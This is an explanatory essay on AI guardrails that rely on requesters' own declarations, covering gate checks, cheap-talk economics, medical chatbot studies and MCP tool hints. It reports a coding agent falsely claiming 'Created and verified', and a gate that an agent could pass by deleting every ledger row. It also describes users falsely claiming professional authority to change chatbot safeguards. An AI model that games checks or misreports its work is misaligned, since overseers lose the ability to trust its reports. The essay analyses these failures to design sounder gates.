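# AI guardrails that depend on users declaring what they do not know

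## How a gate comes to rest on the requester's word

A gate is a step that lets a request or action proceed, stops it, or sends it for review, according to stated conditions. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, send messages and change files, pass through many gates because their mistakes can be hard to undo. Some gates check what the request will affect. Others check a form submitted with the request, on which the requester has stated that the information is complete, that nothing is uncertain, or that the tool about to run only reads data. Such a statement is called a declared field. The requester may be a person, a company, another AI agent or ordinary software.

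Designers use declared fields because a form takes almost no work to add and suits any type of request, and because the requester often knows more about the matter than anyone else. Hospitals, aviation authorities and purchasing departments also rely on them. But a gate that uses them bases its decision on what the requester says, which can be wrong.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks a company's AI agent to delete the accounts of all customers who have bought nothing for three years. Besides the instruction, the form has three fields, and the worker fills them in as "context complete: yes", "unknowns: none" and "confidence: high". The company's lawyers have meanwhile told staff to keep forty of those accounts, which may be evidence in a lawsuit. Nothing on the form mentions this. The gate works through its conditions:

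1. It checks that each field has a value. A blank would send the form back, and there are no blanks.
2. It compares the first field with "yes". The two match.
3. It turns the second field into a list of open questions. "None" becomes an empty list, so the condition "no question on the list is still open" holds.
4. It compares the third field with the minimum for deletions, say "medium". "High" clears it.
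5. All the conditions hold, so the request goes through and the agent deletes the accounts, the forty included.

The gate made every comparison correctly, but it never opened the customer database or the lawyers' list. It checked only three short pieces of text that the worker had typed, and it would have given the same result if they had appeared above an instruction to delete every account in the company.

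The fields on this form make different kinds of claims. "Context complete" is a completeness flag, a claim that all the needed information is there (or, in other settings, that all the work is done). "Unknowns" is an uncertainty declaration, in which the requester lists what is unknown, assumed or doubtful. "Confidence" is the requester's grade of their own judgement. Other forms carry labels that describe a tool, such as a read-only label, which can let an agent run the tool without asking permission. Others record that somebody carried out a step, like the ticks on a surgical checklist, which are sometimes entered for checks that nobody performed. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a larger bundle of claims, with machine-readable manifests of an AI system's bias, energy use and data sources for purchasing software to read.

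Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. An engineer can test a read-only label by running the program and seeing what it changes. Testing a completeness flag means checking whether the requester left anything out, which requires some independent information about what should have been included. A gate that had this information would have less need of the flag.

### Three reasons for a false field

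The worker who typed "context complete: yes" may never have heard of the lawsuit, in which case the answer is honest but false. Software can be in the same position. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a coding agent that kept failing a set of small repair tasks. In a direct test, they asked it for a file in the current directory. It created one in its own scratch directory instead and reported "Created and verified". In the repair tasks, their gate checked the workspace instead of the agent's report, found nothing changed, and rejected all four attempts. A gate that relied on the report would have passed the work on the first attempt.

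The worker may instead know about the lawsuit and keep quiet, because a "no" would send the request to a reviewer for two days and the deletion is due tonight. This is gaming, which means choosing an answer because it passes the gate rather than because it is true. An honest answer delays the worker immediately, while the harm from keeping quiet comes later and mostly affects other people.

The worker may also have rubber-stamped the form, filling in the fields without looking at the facts they describe. The worker entered the same three values as on the last fifty forms, perhaps because a template supplied them. This differs from ignorance because a minute's search would have turned up the lawyers' list, and from gaming because the worker has nothing to hide. If most requests are complete, most of these unexamined answers will be true, and the habit will go unnoticed for a long time.

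The gate's log shows the same "yes" in all these cases, but they call for different treatment. Penalties for false statements may deter a worker who is hiding something and may prompt a careless one to check, but they cannot inform an ignorant one. A more specific question ("Have you checked the legal department's retention list?") helps a careless or ignorant worker but does little to stop one who is determined to hide something. A cross-check, which compares the declaration with a record the requester does not control, works in all these cases. The cases also overlap. A worker who suspects that a list exists, but avoids opening it so as not to have to answer "no", is partly ignorant and partly gaming the gate.

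### Checks answered by their own subject

Bhardwaj and colleagues define this weakness formally. They study the agent harness, the software that runs a model in a loop, lets it attempt a task and decides when the task is finished. In their definition, a procedure *f* extracts the property of interest from *s*, the thing under examination. The check then applies a criterion *Q* to the result and passes *s* if Q(f(s)) is true. The check is self-attested if *s* controls f(s), meaning that *s* can determine what *f* returns whether or not *s* has the property.

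In the deletion example, *s* is the worker together with the request, *f* reads the field "context complete", and *Q* checks whether the value is "yes". The relevant property is that the request contains every needed fact. The worker chooses the field's value and so controls f(s).

Such a check is unsound, meaning that some subject can pass it without having the property. A subject *t* that lacks the property can set f(t) to any value that *Q* accepts, which makes Q(f(t)) true, so *t* passes. Such a value must exist, since otherwise the check would never pass anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the proof deliberately trivial. In their experience, the hard part is noticing that a check has this form, because the line of code that fetches f(s) looks the same whether the value comes from the harness or from the subject.

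They found three such checks in their own software. One rule required a written reason for every passing verdict, and the code tested this by calling the text object's own function for stripping blank spaces and checking whether anything remained. Python lets anyone define a type of text with its own stripping function, so an empty text whose function returned "looks-fine" satisfied the rule. Another check tested an installer against a stand-in for the operating system that accepted every installation, although many real systems refuse the kind this installer performs. In the third, the harness recorded which gate had decided each case, but it got that information from the gate itself. As the paper remarks, the three people who wrote these checks could presumably have proved the proposition on request, but this did not help them.

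The proof shows that false passes are possible but does not show how often they happen. A self-attested check can work well for years among requesters who know the facts and have no reason to hide them.

### The empty ledger

A gate can also fail by passing when the work it should examine is missing or empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a gate vacuous, and they prove that any such gate will pass a worker that deletes the work.

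In their bookkeeping example, an agent had to repair a set of transactions that did not balance. The gate tested that total debits equalled total credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions because its debits and credits both total zero and it has no uncategorized transactions. Deleting every transaction was therefore the easiest way to pass the gate. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not enforce this rule, so it depended on the agent choosing to comply.

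The fix is to require that the thing being checked exists before testing anything else about it. The ledger's gate now also checks for the stored identifiers of the original transactions and fails if even one is missing. Somebody has to judge the minimum that should be there, and setting it too high makes the gate reject legitimate work.

This repair, which requires a value to be present, does not help a self-attested check, because the worker's "yes" is already there. Such a check needs a value from a source other than the worker. The ledger gate already had an independent value, since it did its own arithmetic on the actual ledger, but it still passed an empty ledger.

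A field such as "unknowns: none" has both defects. An empty list automatically meets the condition "no question on the list is still open." If the designer applies the ledger repair and requires at least one entry, the worker can write "the exact number of accounts may vary slightly", mark the question as resolved, and pass. The worker still controls the list, so only a comparison with something like the lawyers' list would catch the missing fact. Bhardwaj and colleagues reduce the remedy to a rule: "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself." The rule is sound, but it does not cover questions that only the requester can answer.

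### Forty-seven defects in one catalogue

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how common vacuous checks were in gates they had written, reviewed and shipped themselves. Their catalogue held 69 small tasks from law, finance, medicine and software engineering, each with its own gate. They mainly tested the gates by taking finished work that a gate had accepted, damaging it in a known way, and checking whether the gate still accepted it. The damage determined the right answer in advance, so the gate's behaviour could not influence the scoring. For a smaller set of tests, five AI agents wrote the damaging edits. The agents saw each task's purpose and the finished work, but not the gate's code.

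The tests found 47 defects, each with its own regression test, though not in 47 separate gates. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in 14 a gate still accepted it after a partial repair. In another 11 the gate reported that it could not run when the work had actually failed, and in 2 it refused sound work. The paper classes all 47 defects as vacuous, a label that fits the 34 wrongful acceptances well but the 2 wrongful refusals badly.

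One of these gates was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a reference file of known law reports, scanned the document for matches, and checked each match against the same file. The gate never checked a made-up citation to a series outside the file, because the citation didn't match the pattern. When the search found no citations, the gate had none to reject, so it passed the document. The document did contain citations, but the gate's own search had missed the ones most likely to be fabricated.

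After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. The researchers distrusted this result because the tests that scored the gates had also guided the repairs. They froze the gates and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content, leaving headings with nothing beneath them or records with every field present but blank. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such pieces, or 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). Ten of the 14 were again statements about every member of an empty collection.

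The 23.3% figure comes from one team's gates on small tasks and should not be taken as an estimate for other teams' gates. Being alert to the defect did little to prevent it, and that finding is more likely to apply elsewhere. The team had named the defect, defined it and repaired dozens of instances before finding it in 14 of their own software tests. One of those tests had been written that same day by an author who had spent the day removing the defect elsewhere. The damage tests also have a limit that matters for declared fields. They alter the work that a gate examines, but a self-attested check is a fault in the code that does the examining, so no number of these tests would have found one. Two AI agents found the three self-attested checks by auditing the code, and the team reproduced each finding by hand.

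### How much an answer is worth

Whether a declared field is useful in practice depends on how often the answer is true, compared with how often requesters would have given it anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this. It says how many times more often an answer is given when it is true than when it is false. For a completeness flag:

likelihood ratio = P(says "complete" | request is complete) ÷ P(says "complete" | request is incomplete)

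Once someone reads "complete" on the form, the odds that the request is complete equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, so the answer carries no information.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 requests lack a needed fact. Requesters whose requests are complete always say so. Of the others, 70% admit that something is missing, and the gate stops those 140 requests. The remaining 60 pass along with the 800 complete requests, so 7.0% of the 860 requests that pass are incomplete. Now suppose requesters learn that admitting a gap brings a delay, and only 10% still admit one. The gate stops 20 requests and lets 980 through, of which 180, or 18.4%, are incomplete.

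| | Stopped | Passed | Incomplete among those passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) | none |
| 70% admit the gap | 140 | 860 | 60 (7.0%) | 3.3 |
| 10% admit the gap | 20 | 980 | 180 (18.4%) | 1.1 |

The odds that a request is complete start at 4 to 1. An answer of "complete" raises them to about 13 to 1 if it comes from the candid group, and to about 4.4 to 1 if it comes from the other group. The form, the gate and its conditions are the same in both versions, and only the consequence of an honest answer differs. A ratio measured while the field was just a survey question may therefore not hold once a gate depends on the answer.

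An auditor could easily miss the decline. In the last row of the table, the gate stops 20 requests, and all 20 are incomplete. An auditor who reviews only those 20 will conclude that the gate is always right. The 180 failures are among the requests that passed, which the auditor has less reason to check.

If requesters with complete requests always declare them "complete", the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of requesters with a gap who admit it. A ratio of 10 requires 90% of them to admit it. Incentives cannot make requesters admit gaps they do not know about. If half of the 200 requesters do not know that a fact is missing, *a* cannot exceed 50% and the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone is honest. If everyone types "yes" without checking, the ratio is 1.

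### What silence gives away

Economists have for decades studied cheap talk, which means messages that take no effort and carry no penalty to send, bind nobody, and cannot be verified by outsiders. A completeness flag that nobody checks afterwards comes close to this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the true value lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Applied to gates, this suggests trusting a requester who would suffer from a wrong decision more than one who would suffer only from a delay. In the extreme case, requesters want approval whatever the facts are, so they all send whichever answer passes, and the answer provides no information.

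Statements are more reliable when they can be verified. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and claim on a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty, so the seller may as well disclose everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. A buyer who can detect any withholding adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is full disclosure.

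Grossman's argument depends on conditions that most gates can't meet, so designers usually can't rely on getting requesters to mention everything by treating every unmentioned fact as bad news. The argument assumes a seller who cannot lie, but "Unknowns: none" is a positive statement that may be false. It also assumes buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and a gate has no similar assurance that the requester has checked the facts.

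Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their firms. One answer is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any information to release. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that uninformed managers cannot prove they are uninformed. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones, and the market, unable to tell them apart, values both groups at something in between.

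Smith illustrates the original argument with students' grade averages, spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal theirs, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by revealing their average. The employer then assumes 2.45 for those still silent, more students come forward, and the process continues to the bottom of the scale. If a quarter of the students do not know their grades, however, Smith's equation for Dye's model gives a cutoff of about 2.67, where the process stops. The students who know that they are below it, a third of all those who know their grades, stay silent. Even if only one student in a hundred does not know, about 9% of the others can stay silent and pass as ignorant. That share rises as real ignorance becomes more common.

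Requesters at a gate are often ignorant in this way, so a missing disclosure does not mean what it means in Grossman's market. People also tend to read too little into silence, even where they should be suspicious according to the theory. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed facts unless they got repeated feedback. The deletion gate treats silence more favourably than those receivers did, because its conditions count an empty list of unknowns as a reason to go ahead.

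## What people leave out when they consult a chatbot

Suppose someone with a bad headache asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor, and the chatbot first asks them to confirm that they have given all the relevant details. To answer correctly, they would need to know which facts matter in a headache, such as how fast it came on and whether the neck is stiff, and someone who knows that has less need of the chatbot. Other users can only confirm that they have mentioned everything that seemed important to them, so they would honestly answer "yes" whether or not a relevant detail was missing.

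Doctors get round this by asking specific questions when they take a history. A patient who would never think to mention how the headache began can easily answer "Did it start suddenly?" *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and what a clinician needs to know. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients to show how much a history can contribute. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis.

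### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people decide for themselves what to tell a model. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The scenarios included irrelevant facts so that participants had to work out which ones mattered.

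Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that counted as relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 responses.

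They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

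Omitted facts can explain only part of this shortfall. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario and in about 69% when they were talking to a participant. This 26-point drop reflects both missing facts and cases where the model misread what the participant had written. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer, and even a perfect completeness flag would not have prevented that loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the correct ones.

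The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what participants had left out. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about a pain but not where it was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

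Another pair of conversations shows how much one detail may matter. Two participants were given a scenario describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a recognised warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the two messages were less alike medically than they look to a layperson. The scenario said that the headache was sudden, so the participant who left this out had read it and presumably did not see its importance. Bean and colleagues instead present the pair as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages, and chance may have played a part, since a model can give different answers to the same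 message.

The transcripts don't show why people left things out. Some participants may have been in a hurry, since they earned £2.25 for the whole study and were not actually ill. At least one seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted what it hadn't been told. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully because they have more at stake, or less fully because they must first notice and remember symptoms that the participants could read off a page.

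The 30 transcripts allow a rough estimate of how much a completeness flag would have helped. Suppose every participant had to declare their first message complete or incomplete, and the seven who later added symptoms all admitted the gap. The other nine participants with incomplete messages would have declared them complete, as would the 14 whose messages really were complete. A declaration of completeness would then have a likelihood ratio of 16 ÷ 9, or about 1.8, and 61% of the messages declared complete would be complete, compared with 47% of all messages. This probably overstates the flag's benefit, because some of the seven added symptoms only after the model asked about them.

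Participants in the study did make one real declaration when they rated their confidence in their answers. They were more confident on average when they had judged the urgency correctly, so the rating carried some information. Unlike a declaration at a gate, however, no decision depended on it.

### Newer models and patients who volunteer little

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the Oxford experiment. Researchers have tested some of these on similar problems, but with written cases or simulated patients instead of members of the public. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on 60 written cases. The models judged the urgency correctly in 81.8% of cases with the original wording and in 78.7% when the same cases were rewritten as free text, so ordinary language lowered accuracy only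 slightly. The rewriting did affect the direction of the errors. When a description was sparse, the models tended to recommend less urgent care than the patient needed, and when it included objective signs of illness, they tended to recommend more.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in consultations with patients played by another language model, and varied how much the patients volunteered. For each case, the patients had the same medical facts, opened with the same question and received the same first reply. They then behaved according to a description hidden from the tested model. One patient was medically informed and volunteered relevant details. Another knew little about medicine, valued privacy, was short of time and volunteered little, but still had to answer a direct question if the answer was available.

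Deng and colleagues compared these two patients in 3,887 matched pairs of conversations. All 20 models did better with the forthcoming patient, by an average of 7.08 points (95% confidence interval 6.37 to 7.80) on a 100-point scale of how well the consultation covered the expected lines of inquiry. The share of the patient's facts that came out in the conversation differed by 15.93 points. The reticent patient had to answer direct questions, so the models could have recovered many of the missing facts by asking. But models often don't ask. When Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the key name from factual questions in *Wrong with Confidence*, five open-weight models sought clarification only about a third of the time.

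In one case, a reticent and a forthcoming version of the same patient consulted GPT-6 Sol about a change in near vision. The reticent version wanted to focus on what to do next. Sol suggested next steps, and the conversation ended after the patient had disclosed 27% of their facts. The forthcoming version mentioned uncorrected long-sightedness and later supplied measurements, which raised the share disclosed to 77% and led Sol to refine its advice. Coverage of the expected inquiry rose from 27 to 69. The grader gave both conversations full marks for meeting the patient's own requests. Having received what they asked for, the reticent patient would have had little reason to report that anything was missing.

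GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, had a similar difficulty when a caregiver asked it to confirm the next steps in a child's treatment. When the caregiver was reticent and never mentioned the child's earlier parasitic disease or history of allergy, inquiry coverage was 45, compared with 91 for a caregiver who volunteered both. A model's general ability does not seem to determine how much it finds out. Across all the simulated patients, Muse Glimmer 30B, one of the weakest models on the benchmark's coding tasks, obtained 72% of the available facts, while GPT-6 Sol, one of the better models on those tasks, obtained 37%.

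These comparisons have two main weaknesses. The forthcoming and reticent patients differed in medical knowledge, patience and concern for privacy as well as in how much they volunteered, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Simulated patients may also be a poor guide to real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans, and did well on different scenarios. The 7-point gap therefore shows that current models still depend on what the patient offers, but it is not an estimate of how much real patients lose by leaving things out.

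The same dependence on the user may affect agents outside medicine. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for simulated users who make agents fail. Each round rewrote the user's standing instructions on how to behave and kept versions that lowered the agent's score. A separate check excluded conversations in which the user had changed the goal or the facts, since the agent could not fairly be blamed for those failures. The check was needed because the researchers had found task-critical errors by the simulated user in 244 of 872 conversations from an earlier benchmark with varied user personalities.

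The search covered seven agents in four areas: telecoms support, mathematics, coding and deliveries. Scores fell in all 28 combinations, with a median drop of 22.9 percentage points. The drops in telecoms ranged from 13.0 to 39.5 points, while in mathematics GLM-5.2 lost only 0.8 points and GPT-5.4 lost 33.7. The search was for the most damaging user behaviour, so these figures are closer to a bad case than a typical one. They also cover awkward behaviour in general, so they don't show how much of the drop came from users who shared too little.

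### Claiming to be a professional

Users also tell chatbots who they are, and this can work like an answer on a form even when there is no form. A model that treats the user as a doctor may leave out warnings or give more detailed information. Usually the model's only evidence of who the user is comes from what the user writes.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in mental health advice. They wrote 19 cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. For each version, they asked 41 models five questions, such as what the model would recommend or whether any medication would help, and asked each question three times, for a total of 35,055 answers. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but in 66% of answers to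 clinicians.

All 41 models showed the pattern, but to very different degrees. One gave the advice in 86% of answers to patients and 18% of answers to clinicians, while another gave it in 94% and 93%. The recommendations also changed. When asked simply what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, the models named the only drug approved for it in the US in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients.

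The clinician versions implied the role through point of view and a professional writing style rather than stating it, so the audit cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the style. The percentages are also approximate, because a language model decided whether each answer advised seeing a professional, and two people who judged the same answers agreed only 77% of the time. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a 29-point difference that goes the same way in 41 models.

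Answering clinicians differently is often sensible, since a psychiatrist gains little from advice to see a professional. Whether it is safe depends on how many of the people who present themselves as clinicians really are clinicians, which no audit of model answers can measure. If patients rarely present themselves this way, doing so may be strong evidence that a user is a clinician, at least until patients learn that it gets them fuller answers.

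Sadi and colleagues tested explicit claims and got a different result. They asked five open-weight models 50 harmless questions to which a safety warning would be relevant, such as why certain cleaning products should not be mixed. The asker was either anonymous or claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. Claiming expertise did not make the models any less likely to include a warning. Together with the audit, this suggests that unverified professional authority changes the safeguards of some models but not others, although the two studies also differed in subject and in what they counted as a safeguard.

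Some users have a motive to mislead a chatbot even though they would suffer the consequences. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with eating disorders often under-report their symptoms, and that some seek approval for behaviour that harms them. The researchers wrote 11,712 prompts that combined different requests with different accounts of the user. Some accounts disclosed an eating disorder, and others misled the model, for example by falsely claiming professional authority or a specialist's approval. The researchers put the prompts to three small open-weight models from 2024, and a clinician reviewed 268 of the answers. The clinician judged up to about 30% of answers to neutral requests unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. None of the models consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe.

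The risky contexts included both honest and false disclosures, so the 68.2% figure does not measure the effect of lying. But these users are an exception to the suggestion, drawn from Crawford and Sobel's model, that a gate should trust a requester more if a wrong decision would hurt that requester. The suggestion works only if the requester regards the outcome as harmful, and a person who wants a dangerously restrictive diet may see a refusal as the harm.

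### Checking age and identity

Providers have begun to replace some of these declarations with checks. A child can pass a date-of-birth field by typing an earlier year. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. Accounts it classes as under 18 receive additional protections. An adult it misclassifies can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

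Inferring age from a user's habits is only partly a cross-check on their stated age, because users control both. Habits are harder to fake than a date of birth, since a teenager would have to know which ones suggest their age and keep up different ones. But this method can also restrict adults who answered truthfully, which rarely happened when users only entered a date of birth. Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's are most at risk. The remedy is to send a photograph of their face to another company, which does not help those who are unwilling to do so.

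An age estimator can let fewer minors through than a date-of-birth field, but it may also restrict some adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18. With a date-of-birth field, all the adults answer truthfully and half of the minors claim to be adults, so an "adult" answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 and 50 minors get through. Suppose an estimator recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. Its "adult" result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and only 10 minors get through. It also restricts 45 adults, a third of the 135 people it classes as minors. If a provider published only the estimator's overall accuracy, 94.5%, readers could not tell how many minors got through or how many adults were restricted.

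OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 for security work, where the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a team, so that safeguards interrupt their defensive work less often. An identity check replaces part of the user's declaration with evidence from outside the conversation. It also makes misuse riskier, because the provider can connect an account to a named person or company.

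Confirming a user's name does not show what they intend to do. A verified security researcher may still be testing a system without its owner's permission. In biology, confirming that an applicant works at a laboratory would not show what a particular experiment is for. These checks also tend to exclude legitimate users who can't easily document their standing. Employer checks disadvantage students and independent researchers, and identity checks disadvantage people who lack an accepted document or have good reason to stay anonymous. Because verification usually happens once, it cannot show who is using the account a month later.

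## Tool labels that let an AI agent skip a permission request

The developer of a software tool can state once that the tool only reads data, and an AI agent's permission gate may rely on that statement for every later call, whereas a chatbot user describes a new problem in every conversation. Many agents receive such statements through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. By July 2026, MCP's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

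An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a customer database or sends an email. The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant. It runs the language model and forwards the model's calls to the server. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. Since March 2025, the protocol has also let the server supply four true-or-false labels, called hints.

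| Hint | What "true" means | Value assumed if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something and not merely add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

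Developers may leave out any of the hints, so the defaults are cautious. A host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, do further harm if called twice, and bring back untrustworthy content from outside.

### One call without a prompt

Suppose the office worker from the deletion example first asks the agent which customers have bought nothing for three years. The company runs its own MCP server, and its tool for finding inactive customers is labeled "readOnlyHint: true".

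1. The host connects to the server and receives the list of tools, with their descriptions and hints.
2. The model picks the tool on the strength of its description and asks the host to call it.
3. The host checks whether it trusts the server. The company runs the server, so it does.
4. The host reads the hint. Because the value is "true", it skips the confirmation dialog.
5. The host forwards the call, the server runs the tool's code, and the worker sees a list of customers.

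If a later version of the code also suspended the accounts it found, the host would go through the same steps, and the worker would see the same list without having had a chance to refuse. The model has no access to the code, and the host does not check it. The developer, who is the requester here, declared the label, perhaps months before the call.

### The argument over an untrusted flag

According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post, MCP's designers discussed this problem before they adopted the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (The client is the part of the host that talks to the server.) Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

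As a compromise, the designers kept the labels but called them all hints, required clients to treat them as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, states more strictly that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

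This leaves open what makes a server trusted. A company has good reason to trust a server it runs itself behind a login. But the protocol's maintainers report that most clients trust any server the user installs. With those clients, a user who installs an unknown server also accepts all its labels. Trust also protects better against lies than against mistakes, since an honest developer may add a write operation to a tool and forget to change its label.

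The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce it. They argue that a proposed label that is useful only when true needs to be a contract, with the guarantee provided by something like access permissions or a sandbox, which confines a program to approved files and connections. By this test, the read-only hint needs to be a contract whenever a host uses it to skip a permission prompt. Yet the maintainers also list skipping the prompt as an example of what a client might do with the hint.

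Developers have proposed several more labels, including some for secret data and unsafe output. GitHub and OpenAI proposed labels for trust and sensitivity after they found gaps while running MCP in their own products. An interest group now reviews the proposals as a set. Its Model Context Protocol charter of April 2026 covered six proposals and listed four for discussion, all still drafts. The group can recommend changes but cannot adopt them. It is also considering labels that change between calls, which would suit a tool that reads or writes depending on its inputs.

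### Descriptions compared with code

The largest tool-by-tool comparison of what developers declare with what their code does concerns the written descriptions, not the four hints. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They treat a tool as a pair, with a description *D* and code *C*. If *F* stands for what a tool does for its user and *E* for its effects on the surroundings, their definition amounts to this:

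a tool is inconsistent if F(D) ≠ F(C) or E(C) ⊈ E(D)

The first condition catches a description that claims more than the code does, less than it does, or something different. The second catches effects that the description omits, but allows the description to mention effects that never occur.

The program DCIChecker finds each tool in the server's code and extracts its description. It then collects the tool's main function, the helper functions it relies on (up to three calls deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It gives all this to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice, once to ask whether the description and the code are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

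The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 pairs that the researchers also judged by hand, the first prompt alone found 47.2% of the inconsistent pairs. The second prompt found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With the full procedure, 96.0% of alarms were correct (precision), and 97.5% of the inconsistent pairs were found (recall).

The recall figure is probably too high for the whole collection. Half of the 400 pairs came from those the program had classified as inconsistent, although it classified only about one pair in nine that way. It was wrong about 5 of the 200 pairs it had classified as consistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent pairs among the 15,123 it classified as consistent, which would put its recall nearer 83%.

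DCIChecker reported 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the 19,200. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no usable description to compare, the share is 11.2% of the remaining 17,030. Correcting for both false alarms and missed cases would raise it to about 13%.

Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases. The most common kind was overclaiming (35.4% of all cases), where the description includes something the code does not do. Developers have some reason to write attractive descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when servers did the same job, models picked one whose description met the study's quality standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

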